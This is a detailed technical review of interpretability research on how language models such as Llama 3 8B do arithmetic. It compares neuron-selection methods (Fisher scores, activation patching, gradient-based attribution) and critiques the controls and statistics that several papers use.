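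The experiments also lack a comparison with random neurons, though the paper does use random pairs of prompts as a baseline when comparing activations. The circuits together cover about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, and overwriting thousands of activations may disturb the answer whichever neurons are chosen. Patching equally many random neurons from the same layers would show how much of the 79-point loss is specific to the units circuit. The three circuits serve as partial controls for one another, since a general disturbance would not mainly affect the units digit in one case and the hundreds digit in another. But they differ in size, and comparing them doesn't show how much damage patching an arbitrary set of neurons would do.

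A successful patch also doesn't show whether the neurons do the addition or only pass on an operand's digit. In the example pair, the first operand's units digit is 3 in both prompts, and the second operand's changes from 6 to 2. If a group of neurons only passed on the second operand's digit and later neurons did the addition, patching the group would still turn 579 into 575. Stolfo and colleagues separated these two possibilities for whole layers by using pairs with different operands and the same result. Baeumel and colleagues' pairs can't separate them, because changing only one operand always changes the result.

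### Carries

The experiments so far avoid carries, which are why people can't add the columns of a sum independently. Baeumel and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs each. In one, the base is 347 + 231 = 578, as before, and the source is 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 = 12 carries a 1 into the tens. Patching the units neurons should produce 582 if they also convey the carry, and 572 if they convey only the units digit.

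The variant without the carry gained the most probability, and the carry-adjusted one gained much less. The same happened one column to the left, where patching the tens neurons with 347 + 482 = 829 as the source favoured 528 over 628. The paper gives these results only as bar charts. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the circuits work largely independently and that some other mechanism probably handles carries.

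It is reasonable to infer that the units neurons don't convey the carry, but the units circuit may lack carry information simply because the selection left out the neurons that have it. Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons on 1,000 prompts without carries. A neuron that responds only when the units add up to 10 or more would have been inactive on all of them, so the Fisher score could not have found it.

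The tens neurons might also compute the carry themselves. The patch replaces the activations of the units neurons, but the residual stream still contains the operand digits that attention brought from the base prompt, where 7 + 1 produces no carry. Tens neurons that read those digits directly would still write a 7, and the answer would be 572. So the carry could well be part of the tens circuit. Testing this would require patching the tens neurons with activations from a prompt with the same tens digits but a carry from the units.

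### Addition and subtraction

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that addition and subtraction rely on mostly distinct neurons, even though both use the same operand digits. They ranked the neurons in each layer by Fisher score, once for each operator, and counted how many of the top 100 appear in both lists. Averaged over layers 15 to 24, the overlap is 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds.

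These percentages are low but well above chance. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 14,336 would share about 0.7% of their entries. An overlap of 19% is 27 times that, so the two operations do share some neurons. The overlap also varies widely between layers, from 45% at layer 20 to 0% at layer 24 for the hundreds digit. Neurons that track a digit of one operand are the obvious candidates for sharing, since both operations need that digit.

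The counts for longer lists look odd. In layer 20, the two lists for the units digit share 7 neurons in the top 50 and still only 7 in the top 1,000, where chance would produce about 70. The same thing happens in many other layers, especially for the tens digit. Most likely, at least one of the lists contained far fewer than 1,000 neurons, but the percentages were calculated as if it were full. For the tens digit, the number of shared neurons is the same in the top 50 and the top 100 in six of the ten layers, so the 9.2% figure may also be too low.

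### Reading the digits from the selected neurons

To check whether the selected neurons contain enough information to identify the digits, Baeumel and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, a classification method. For each layer and digit position, they trained two classifiers to recognize the digit pair, one using all the layer's MLP activations and the other using only the selected neurons. The classifiers using only the selected neurons stayed accurate, especially in layers 15 to 24, but accuracy dropped in later layers. They were accurate across thresholds for the units and hundreds, while the tens needed a low threshold, which selects more neurons. The paper shows these results only in graphs, as it does for the carries.

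Baeumel and colleagues call this sufficiency, meaning that a classifier can recover the digit pair from the selected neurons. Sufficiency of a circuit is a stronger claim, that the model can still add when the rest of it is ablated, and they did not test this. Their result is also unsurprising, because they chose the neurons for their ability to separate digit pairs. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs can fit 1,000 prompts perfectly, so the accuracies mean little unless they were measured on held-out prompts, which the description of the test does not mention.

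The comparison of activations has a similar weakness, because a high Fisher score already implies that a neuron's activation is similar within a class. When two prompts have the same digit pair in the units column, the activations of the units neurons at layer 15 have an average cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), compared with 0.72 for random pairs of prompts. At layer 24 the averages are 0.58 and 0.34. These differences are consistent, but they add little to the evidence from patching.

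### Why Gemma 2 has no units circuit

Gemma 2 9B generates one digit at a time, and Baeumel and colleagues examined it just before it generates the hundreds digit. Operand information reaches the final token at layer 28. From that layer to the last, the hundreds circuit includes 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons on average. The tens circuit is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically. No neuron passes the threshold for the units circuit.

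This fits the task, since the first output digit depends only on the hundreds digits and any carry from the tens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models generally look only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for two operands. One-digit lookahead can fail on a sum such as 347 + 255 = 602, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry into the hundreds therefore depends on the units. A model that looks no further than the tens can't determine whether the first digit is 5 or 6.

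The missing units circuit is also a useful check on the Fisher score. Gemma's prompt contains the units digits, as Llama's does, but no MLP neuron at the final token scores above the threshold for them. So a high score requires the model to bring the digits to the position where it forms its answer, not just to have them in the prompt.

The patching result for Gemma is much less informative. Overwriting the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the source's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points, but Baeumel and colleagues themselves call the test somewhat trivial. The patch replaces most of the neurons in each layer, so the model has little information except what comes from the source prompt.

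### Related experiments by other groups

Later work includes the controls missing here, though for neurons chosen by other methods. Naganna and colleagues used 100 prompts to select neurons in Llama 3 8B and a separate 100 to test them, and they compared each circuit with an equal number of random neurons. Ablating the selected neurons seriously damaged the model's answers, while ablating the random ones had little effect. This suggests that the damage depends on which neurons are ablated, not just how many, but the circuits were much smaller than Baeumel and colleagues' and were not divided by digit position.

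Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, changed single digits of Llama 3 8B's answers with far fewer neurons. They started from 320 neurons with a large measured effect on the answer and trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from their activations. They then ranked the neurons for each digit by the classifier's weights. To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activations when the answer ends in 7. They used 8,000 prompts for training and held out 2,000 for evaluation.

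Patching the Fisher-selected neurons worked in 81.4% of cases for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens, but only 39.0% for the hundreds, even with the top 100 neurons. Baeumel and colleagues had their greatest success with the hundreds, so the two methods differ in which digit is easiest to change. One possible reason is that a Fisher-selected hundreds circuit also includes neurons that track the rough size of the result, and patching 100 neurons may not replace enough of them. The success rates cover only the targeted digit, so they don't show whether the other digits stayed the same.

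In the units column, changing a final 0 to a 2 succeeded 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 succeeded only 29.9% of the time. Nearby digits were generally easier to exchange than distant ones. Du and colleagues suspect this is related to how the model represents numbers, which earlier work describes as roughly circular for each digit. If so, an incomplete patch could leave the model with a digit that belongs to neither the base nor the source. Such answers may account for some of the 30 points missing from the units experiment, but this is a guess that would need to be checked against the full output.

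*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) partly supports this finding. It traces how individual neurons contribute to the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later, instruction-tuned relative of Llama 3 8B. Some contributions depend on the units digit of the sum (neuron 10677 in layer 21, for example) and others on the tens digit (neuron 9549 in layer 28). Searching for neurons by their contributions to the answer therefore also finds digit-specific neurons. Most of Baeumel and colleagues' patches for addition in the 8B model stop at layer 24, before the layer that contains the tens-digit example.

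It is less certain that the digits are fully independent. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) edits single digits by adding a vector to the residual stream at the final token. A vector that changes a digit in one context fails in another unless it is suitably rotated, and control edits fail. A neuron's value vector is fixed, so if the direction that encodes a digit changes with context, the model must produce that direction with a different mixture of neurons each time. A fixed list of units neurons would then capture only part of what sets the units digit.

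## Causal effect: ranking neurons by patching them one at a time

The Fisher score finds candidate neurons, and patching them then tests whether they affect the answer. A researcher can also skip the score, patch every neuron separately and keep the ones that change the answer most. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the later MLP layers of Llama 3 8B in a 2025 ICLR paper. Several later studies use their procedure or a version that takes less compute.

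### The effect of a single neuron

The measure is the indirect effect, which Stolfo and colleagues had used for whole layers. It is half the sum of the source answer's relative gain in probability and the base answer's relative loss, where the loss is divided by the base answer's probability after the patch. Equivalently, it is the average of two ratios, minus 1. If a patch raises the source answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the base answer's from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratios are 0.03/0.01 = 3 and 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the effect is (3 + 2)/2 − 1 = 1.5.

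A single pair of prompts can distort a ranking, because a tiny starting probability inflates these ratios. If the source answer had started at 0.0001 and gained the same 0.02, its ratio would be 201 and the effect would be 100.5. Researchers average the effect over many pairs, but one such pair among 100 still adds about 1 to a neuron's average. That could rank that neuron above one with an effect of 0.9 on every pair.

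This sensitivity also helps the measure detect neurons whose effects would not show up in the model's accuracy. When the model is almost certain of the base answer, a small patch hardly lowers that answer's probability, but it can still triple the probability of an unlikely source answer.

However, the measure treats helpful and harmful neurons unequally. The effect has no upper limit, but it can't fall below −1 because the ratios are never negative. If the patch in the example had worked in reverse, raising the base answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowering the source answer's from 0.03 to 0.01, the effect would be −0.58 rather than −1.5. A neuron that makes the right answer less likely ranks at the bottom, however strong its influence.

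Nikankin and colleagues draw source prompts at random, so they may pair "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =". Unlike the Fisher score, this method requires no prior idea of what a neuron might distinguish. But a neuron can have a high effect for several reasons. In this pair, it could matter because it distinguishes minus from plus, or large operands from small ones, without tracking any particular digit.

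### Down to 200 neurons per layer

The study covers all four operators, with operands from 0 to 300. For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. The model answers all 200 correctly. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they did not put solved examples before each problem, because the circuit might then have included components that only process the examples.

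They first patched whole attention heads and MLP layers. The resulting circuits have an average faithfulness of 0.96, from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Addition, subtraction and division each need only six heads, while multiplication needs 20.

They then patched the neurons in the later MLP layers one by one and found that very few had a large effect. To see how many the model needs, they kept the highest-ranked neurons in each layer from 16 onwards and mean-ablated the rest, together with the heads outside the circuit. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.4%), or 3,200 over 16 layers, was enough for high faithfulness.

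The full circuit also includes the MLPs in earlier layers, which kept all their neurons, in addition to these 3,200. In a separate test on the first MLP layer, which processes each operand before attention moves it, 1% of the neurons were enough. Some of them respond to simple properties of a number. Neuron 8969, for example, is active for numbers that end in 8, and neuron 7101 for numbers above 100.

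Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J gave similar results. Pythia and GPT-J solve only 30% and 23% of the sums, so their results are less relevant to how a competent model adds.

### How much the operators share

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, so they treat the four operators as separate circuits at the neuron level. The 45% seems to come from the average intersection over union for pairs of operators, which is 54%. This statistic divides the number of neurons that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of 3,200 with an intersection over union of 54% share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each list. On average, then, about 30% of one operator's important neurons are missing from another's list, and the share missing from all three other lists can't be larger than that.

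The 70% overlap is much higher than the 9% to 20% that Baeumel and colleagues found between the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction. The comparison is rough, because the 70% is an average over all pairs of operators, while Baeumel and colleagues compared shorter lists for individual digit positions. But ranking neurons by causal effect instead of Fisher score probably also contributes to the difference. A neuron that tracks the rough size of an operand is useful for any operator, so it could have a large effect for all of them, yet it would have a low Fisher score for the units and tens.

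### Matching neurons to heuristics

A large effect doesn't show what a neuron responds to. Nikankin and colleagues therefore plotted the activations of their top neurons for every pair of operands and found that many follow simple rules, which they call heuristics. They defined five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 (neuron 12439, layer 24) |
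| Modulo | the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 (neuron 1647, layer 29) |
| Pattern | the tens digit of a sum is 6 (neuron 2919, layer 31) |
| Identical operands | both numbers in a subtraction are the same (neuron 8806, layer 30) |
| Multiple results | the result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Rules of the first three types can apply to an operand as well as to the result. When a neuron's activation depends on both operands, its value vector tends to raise the logits of the matching answers directly. For example, neuron 8806 promotes "0", the result of subtracting a number from itself. When the activation depends on only one operand, the value vector often doesn't promote any obviously related answers, and the neuron presumably supplies information to later layers.

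An algorithm then assigned the labels. It records the neuron's activation on all prompts for one operator. For a rule about the result, it multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer, which estimates how much the neuron promotes that answer. If k prompts satisfy the rule, the algorithm computes the share of the neuron's k highest-scoring prompts that satisfy it. The neuron gets the label if this share is at least 60%, and it can get several labels.

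The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. With operands from 0 to 300, about 9,000 additions have a first operand that ends in 8. An unrelated neuron would match that rule on about 10% of its top 9,000 prompts, so 60% is strong evidence. But half of all additions have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would match that rule about 50% of the time. A neuron that responds only to first operands ending in 2 or 8 would reach about 62%, and the algorithm would label it a detector of even numbers.

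The algorithm classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator, but it could match each neuron to any of a large number of rules. The modulo type alone includes 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to either operand or to the result. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating the errors manually. They also matched only neurons with a large effect, and without the same figure for ordinary neurons, it is hard to say how much of the 91% is specific to arithmetic.

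Du and colleagues tried this kind of matching on 320 high-effect neurons, and only 66 received a label. They allowed only rules about a single digit of the result, so their figure doesn't contradict the 91%. Their linear classifier identified each result digit with more than 90% accuracy from the same 320 activations, so much of the information about digits must lie in neurons whose strongest activations don't follow any of these rules, or in combinations of neurons.

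### Knocking out a heuristic

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly hurt prompts that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested each heuristic on 100 prompts that fit and 100 that don't. They set the activations of all neurons labelled with that heuristic to zero, and accuracy usually fell further on the prompts that fit. The average drop was 29 points, from 95%. The 95% is odd, because both sets were supposed to contain only prompts the model answers correctly. It may be the model's overall accuracy, which the paper also gives as 95%.

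Despite the 29-point drop, the model still solved most of these prompts. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to some of the prompts their label covers, and each prompt fits several heuristics, so the remaining heuristics still promote the right answer. They call this combination of many weak contributions a "bag of heuristics".

In their other test, they listed all the heuristics that each prompt fits, ablated the neurons that best match those heuristics, and compared the result with ablating the same number of neurons whose heuristics don't apply. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated the matching neurons. The non-matching neurons are a better control than random neurons from the whole layer, because they also have a large effect on arithmetic.

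Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, though. A neuron's label comes from the prompts on which it is most active, so neurons whose labels fit a prompt are likely to be active on it. Many of the others will already be close to zero, so setting them to zero changes little. The test therefore shows that the neurons active on a prompt matter for its answer, but it can't show that the verbal rules describe them correctly. A sharper control would ablate equally active neurons whose labels don't fit the prompt.

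Nikankin and colleagues repeated the prompt-based test on Pythia 6.9B at several points in training, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every point. The neurons that still had the same heuristic at the end of training accounted for 79% of what the heuristic neurons contributed earlier. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics develop gradually and don't replace some other way of doing arithmetic. That seems right for the period they studied, but the model wasn't good enough to test before step 23,000.

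### Why some answers are wrong

With operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B solves 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions, but 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors, using 50 prompts that the model gets right and 50 that it gets wrong. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average than the solved ones, which counts against the explanation that too few heuristics apply to the difficult prompts.

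The other explanation was that the matching neurons promote the right answer too weakly. To test it, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the correct answer's logit in the neuron's value vector and summed the products. The total was slightly higher for the solved prompts, and they concluded that weak promotion is the main reason for the errors.

A slight difference between two groups of 50 is weak evidence. Even a clear difference wouldn't explain much, because an answer is wrong exactly when another token has a higher logit than the correct one. Explaining the errors would require finding out which neurons promoted the wrong number and why they were active.

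### Steering the answer

Du and colleagues used the same effect measure to find the neurons for their steering experiments. They ranked all neurons in layers 16 to 31 together and kept the top 320, or 0.14% of them. Setting these 320 to zero reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they set 320 random neurons to zero instead, accuracy was 92.1%. Ranking by causal effect clearly finds neurons that the model needs for addition, but this test doesn't show that the 320 could do the addition by themselves.

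Steering works less well in other models and for subtraction. The success rate for the units digit of a sum was 81.4% in Llama 3 8B, but 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. For subtraction in the 8B model, the rate was 61.4%, even though Du and colleagues located twice as many neurons and changed up to three times as many at once.

They also list ten failed attempts to change a final 0, five with 2 as the target and five with 4. The model gave the original, correct answer in six of them and no number in the other four. This is some evidence against the idea that an incomplete intervention makes the model output a digit that is neither the original nor the target, but ten cases are very few.

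The same technique corrected 213 of the 388 sums for which the model had given a wrong units digit. This shows that the neurons can override a mistake that arose elsewhere in the network. It doesn't make the model better at arithmetic, because the researcher has to know the right digit to choose which neurons to change.

### Equations, code and word problems

The experiments so far use bare equations, but models also have to do arithmetic in stories and programs. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B solves 75% of a set of multiplications when they are written as equations, 97% when written as Python code and 65% when written as word problems. They wanted to know whether the model uses different neurons for different formats.

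They ranked the neurons by causal effect for each format and kept those that appear in all three lists. The overlap was largest, as a proportion of list length, for lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition, the shared set contains 784 neurons, whereas three random lists of even 500 neurons per layer would have only about 10 in common. When they mean-ablated the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, shared sets from lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model for addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons.

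For each pair of formats, Naganna and colleagues took up to 600 calculations that the model solved in one format and got wrong in the other. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. It corrected about 90% of failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but worked less reliably when they came from code. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

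Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails in one format because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment supports the claim that these neurons carry the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, since the successful run had already computed the right answer and the patch may simply have copied it. The original mistake could come from an earlier layer that encoded the word problem incorrectly, for example. The researchers describe a control with activations from a different calculation but report no result for it in the text.

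They also applied the heuristic labels separately in each format. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% to 24.8% for the other operators. Shuffling the labels at random gave about 5% for addition and at most 2.4% for the others, so the neurons keep part of their role across formats. Exact agreement is a strict standard, because a neuron that scores 0.61 for a rule in one format and 0.59 in another counts as a mismatch. Still, 30.6% is a weak basis for the paper's claim that the shared neurons implement the same heuristics. For addition, 190 of the 784 shared neurons received no label.

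### Millions of runs

Patching takes one run per neuron for each pair of prompts, or about 23 million runs per operator, but a program can reduce the computation in each run. A patch at the final token leaves all earlier layers and tokens unchanged, so the program can store those results and recompute only the last token's path through the remaining layers. On a short prompt, this takes less than a tenth of the computation of a full run, though the number of runs stays the same.

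Naganna and colleagues reduced that number by patching only 2,000 neurons per layer, which they chose using attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect. This left 3.2 million runs for each operator and format.

In the earlier paper *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) avoided patching neurons one by one because they considered it impractical. They first disabled each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 7B (2023) in turn. Disabling one head in layer 17 reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

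Yu and Ananiadou then looked for the neurons that depend on this head. They scored each neuron by adding only its output to the residual stream at its layer, converting the stream directly into a prediction, and measuring how much the log probability of the answer increased. They computed the scores with and without the head and ranked neurons by the difference, so each prompt needs only two runs plus a calculation for every neuron. On "3+5=", the top neuron is number 3696 in layer 28, whose value vector promotes "8", "eight" and "VIII". Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.13 when they disabled the head.

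For one-digit additions and subtractions, disabling the top 99 neurons reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by only 3.9%. These numbers look better than those for Llama 3 8B, but Yu and Ananiadou chose a new set of 99 neurons for every calculation, according to how much each neuron promoted that calculation's answer. The result shows that few neurons matter for any one answer, but addition as a whole may still depend on a much larger set. The score also omits a neuron's effect through later neurons, which patching captures.

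### Neurons that back each other up

The main limit of patching neurons one at a time is that it misses neurons that can replace each other. Suppose neurons A and B both feed a later neuron C, and either is enough to activate it. Patching only one of them changes nothing, because the other keeps C active. Both score zero, even though patching them together would change the answer. Testing every pair is infeasible, since 229,376 neurons form about 26 billion pairs.

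Researchers call such compensation self-repair and have often observed it, though mostly in attention rather than in MLP neurons. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a seven-billion-parameter model increased the effect of another. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with losses.

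Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. A head with a large direct contribution can therefore show only a small effect in a patching experiment, and no fixed correction can recover the difference.

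In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied the same phenomenon in single neurons and other components while models judged statements true or false. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, one neuron in layer 18 accounts for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. A neuron in layer 23 slightly opposes that verdict in the intact model, but supports it once the signal from layer 18 is weak or reversed enough. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons always counteract the earlier neuron in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on in response to damage. Ablating the earlier neuron only removes the signal they were counteracting. Of the 81 later components they tested in four models, 52 behaved this way, while 16 reinforced the signal.

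If arithmetic works the same way, patching a strong neuron will underestimate its contribution, and the ranking will miss opposing neurons because their own effect is close to zero or negative. None of these three studies tested arithmetic, so the size of the problem there is uncertain, but Du and colleagues' ablation gives a rough upper limit. When they set their 320 neurons to zero, Llama 3 8B solved almost no additions, so any backups the ranking missed could not solve them alone.

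## Gradient-based attribution: estimating every neuron's effect at once

Patching neurons one by one takes millions of runs because each run measures only one effect. With just one forward and one backward pass through the model, researchers can calculate derivatives that show how fast the output changes with each neuron's activation, then use them to estimate the effect of patching each neuron. Naganna and colleagues used these estimates only to choose which neurons to patch, but other researchers build whole circuits from them. The estimates rely on the output changing in proportion to the change in a neuron's activation, which is often roughly true but can be badly wrong.

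### From a patch to a slope

Take a single neuron and keep everything else about the base prompt fixed. The output measure M, for example the logit of 773 minus the logit of 578, then depends only on the neuron's activation a. The true effect of a patch is

effect = M(a_source) − M(a_base)

and finding the first term requires a separate run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed under that name in 2022, uses a first-order Taylor approximation instead. It extends the curve as a straight line from the base activation:

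effect ≈ (a_source − a_base) × M′(a_base)

If the activation is 0.5 on the base prompt and 2.0 on the source prompt, and the derivative M′ is 0.04, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06.

Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, so the estimate becomes −a × M′(a), or −0.02 in the example. Without the minus sign, this is activation times gradient, which estimates how much the neuron adds to M compared with being switched off. It needs no source prompt, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text.

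To first order, the indirect effect used in the patching studies equals half the change in the logit difference between the source and base answers. The two differ when the changes are large. In the earlier example, where the patch tripled the source answer's probability and halved the base answer's, the indirect effect was 1.5, but half the change in the logit difference is 0.90. A gradient estimate would therefore be too low here even if the logits responded linearly to the neuron.

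### One backward pass for all neurons

The backward pass starts from M and works back through the layers with the chain rule. At each layer and token position it yields a vector G with 4,096 entries, one for each entry of the residual stream just after that layer. Each entry of G is the rate at which M changes with the corresponding entry of the stream. An MLP neuron can affect M only by adding its value vector v to the stream, so its derivative is the dot product

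M′(a) = v · G

If the stream had only two entries, v = (0.3, −0.1) and G = (0.2, 0.2) would give a derivative of 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. All 14,336 neurons in a layer share the same G at a given position, so a single matrix multiplication gives all their derivatives. Each derivative depends on the direction of the neuron's value vector, which a record of activations doesn't include.

Gradient-based attribution takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). For 100 pairs, that is 300 passes, compared with 23 million for patching each component separately. The saving matters even more when each neuron is counted separately at every token position, because the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt.

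Kramár and colleagues recommend patching components exactly in order of their estimates, largest first, and discarding any whose true effect is small. This removes false positives but still misses important neurons with low estimates. To judge how many they have missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and check whether the output changes. They also average the absolute values of the estimates across prompts, because a neuron that pushes towards the answer on some prompts and away from it on others could otherwise average close to zero.

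### When the slope is zero but the effect isn't

Suppose the output is min(h, 1), the smaller of h and 1, and the neuron's activation h is 2. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if h changes slightly, so the gradient is 0, and the estimate, activation times gradient, is also 0. But setting h to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The estimate misses this drop because the curve is flat at h = 2 and falls only when h is below 1.

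The estimate can also be too large. If h is 0.5 and a patch raises it to 2, the gradient at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 1.5, but the output rises by only 0.5.

Integrated gradients (Sundararajan et al., 2017) averages the gradient along the whole path between the two activations. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient of min(h, 1) is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives the correct effect of 1. In practice, a program estimates the average from a limited number of points. With five equally spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), only the first two have a gradient of 1, so the estimated effect is 0.8. With 25 points, it is 0.96.

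*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues, describes several ways to apply this inside a language model. One moves the neuron's own activation from its source value to its base value, as in the example. Another, known from the circuit-finding method EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' input vectors in small steps and runs the whole network on each blend. It then multiplies the neuron's average gradient by the total change in its activation. This is exact only if the activation changes at a constant rate. For example, if the activation h rises as 2t² while the blend t goes from 0 to 1, h stays below 1 for 71% of the steps, and the estimate for min(h, 1) is 1.41 instead of 1. A third version, conductance, avoids this error by multiplying each step's gradient by the change in activation at that step.

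When the whole network moves along the path together, integrated gradients can credit backup neurons that one-at-a-time patching misses. Suppose the output is min(A + B, 1), with neurons A and B both at 1. Patching either neuron to 0 leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are 0. But if A and B rise from 0 to 1 together, both gradients are 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the effect of patching both neurons to 0 at once.

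### How large the errors are in practice

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and measured effects for edges, the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The paper concludes that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That doesn't follow if the line is an ordinary regression line. An R² of 0.27 with this slope means the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so scatter alone could account for the low slope. The estimate for the most extreme edge was too high, though, because the curve flattened on the way to the source value.

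The errors may come from only a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the error on GPT-2. A component's error on one set of prompts also resembles its error on another, so a few exact patches can help correct many estimates.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the neuron's own activation function. In three models, the curvature of the whole response was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction.

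Their own remedy adds the second term of the Taylor series:

effect ≈ (a_source − a_base) × M′ + ½ × (a_source − a_base)² × M″

where M″ is the second derivative of M, taken through the whole network. They also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to get a reliability score. A value near 0 suggests that the straight line is adequate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches they split the path into several steps and recompute both derivatives at each one. With five steps this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

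The correction is less attractive for single neurons. As defined, it treats one component at a time and needs one forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the neuron directly needs only one forward pass. It also fails on min(h, 1) at h = 2 if taken in a single step, because both the first and second derivatives are 0 there.

Kramár and colleagues focus on important components that the estimate ranks too low. One cause is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. A small change then hardly affects the head's attention, although a full patch may redirect it. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only from there on. This improves the estimates for the inputs to attention heads, but not for MLP neurons.

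The other cause is cancellation, which can affect any component. Suppose a neuron directly raises the answer's logit by 1.00, but later layers counteract 0.90 of that, leaving an effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the counteraction by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated effect falls to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time switching off the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Llama 3 8B needs 32 backward passes, which still take little compute.

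### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining the outputs of neural networks. The basic idea is to treat a nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on that prompt. At h = 2, min(h, 1) outputs 1, so its factor is 0.5. Holding that factor constant gives the correct effect of removing the neuron, 2 × 0.5 = 1, with only one backward pass. The estimate can be wrong for other patches. If h changes from 2 to 1.5, the same factor predicts a drop of 0.25, but the output stays at 1.

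In a Llama model, RelP uses these rules:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization of the residual stream | Hold the divisor constant |
| S(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Hold the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two neuron inputs | Halve the gradient |

The last rule prevents double counting. In the gated neuron from the beginning, g·x was 2, u·x was 0.5 and the activation was 0.88. With the factor in S held constant, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 0.88 for both g·x and u·x, which sum to twice the activation. Halving these gives 0.44 each, which sum to the activation. With ordinary gradients, the values before halving would be 1.09 for g·x and 0.88 for u·x.

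These rules affect only the steps between a neuron and the output. Only the final normalization comes after a neuron in the last layer, so RelP and ordinary gradients should differ little there and more in earlier layers. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it also ignores any influence a neuron has on which positions later heads attend to.

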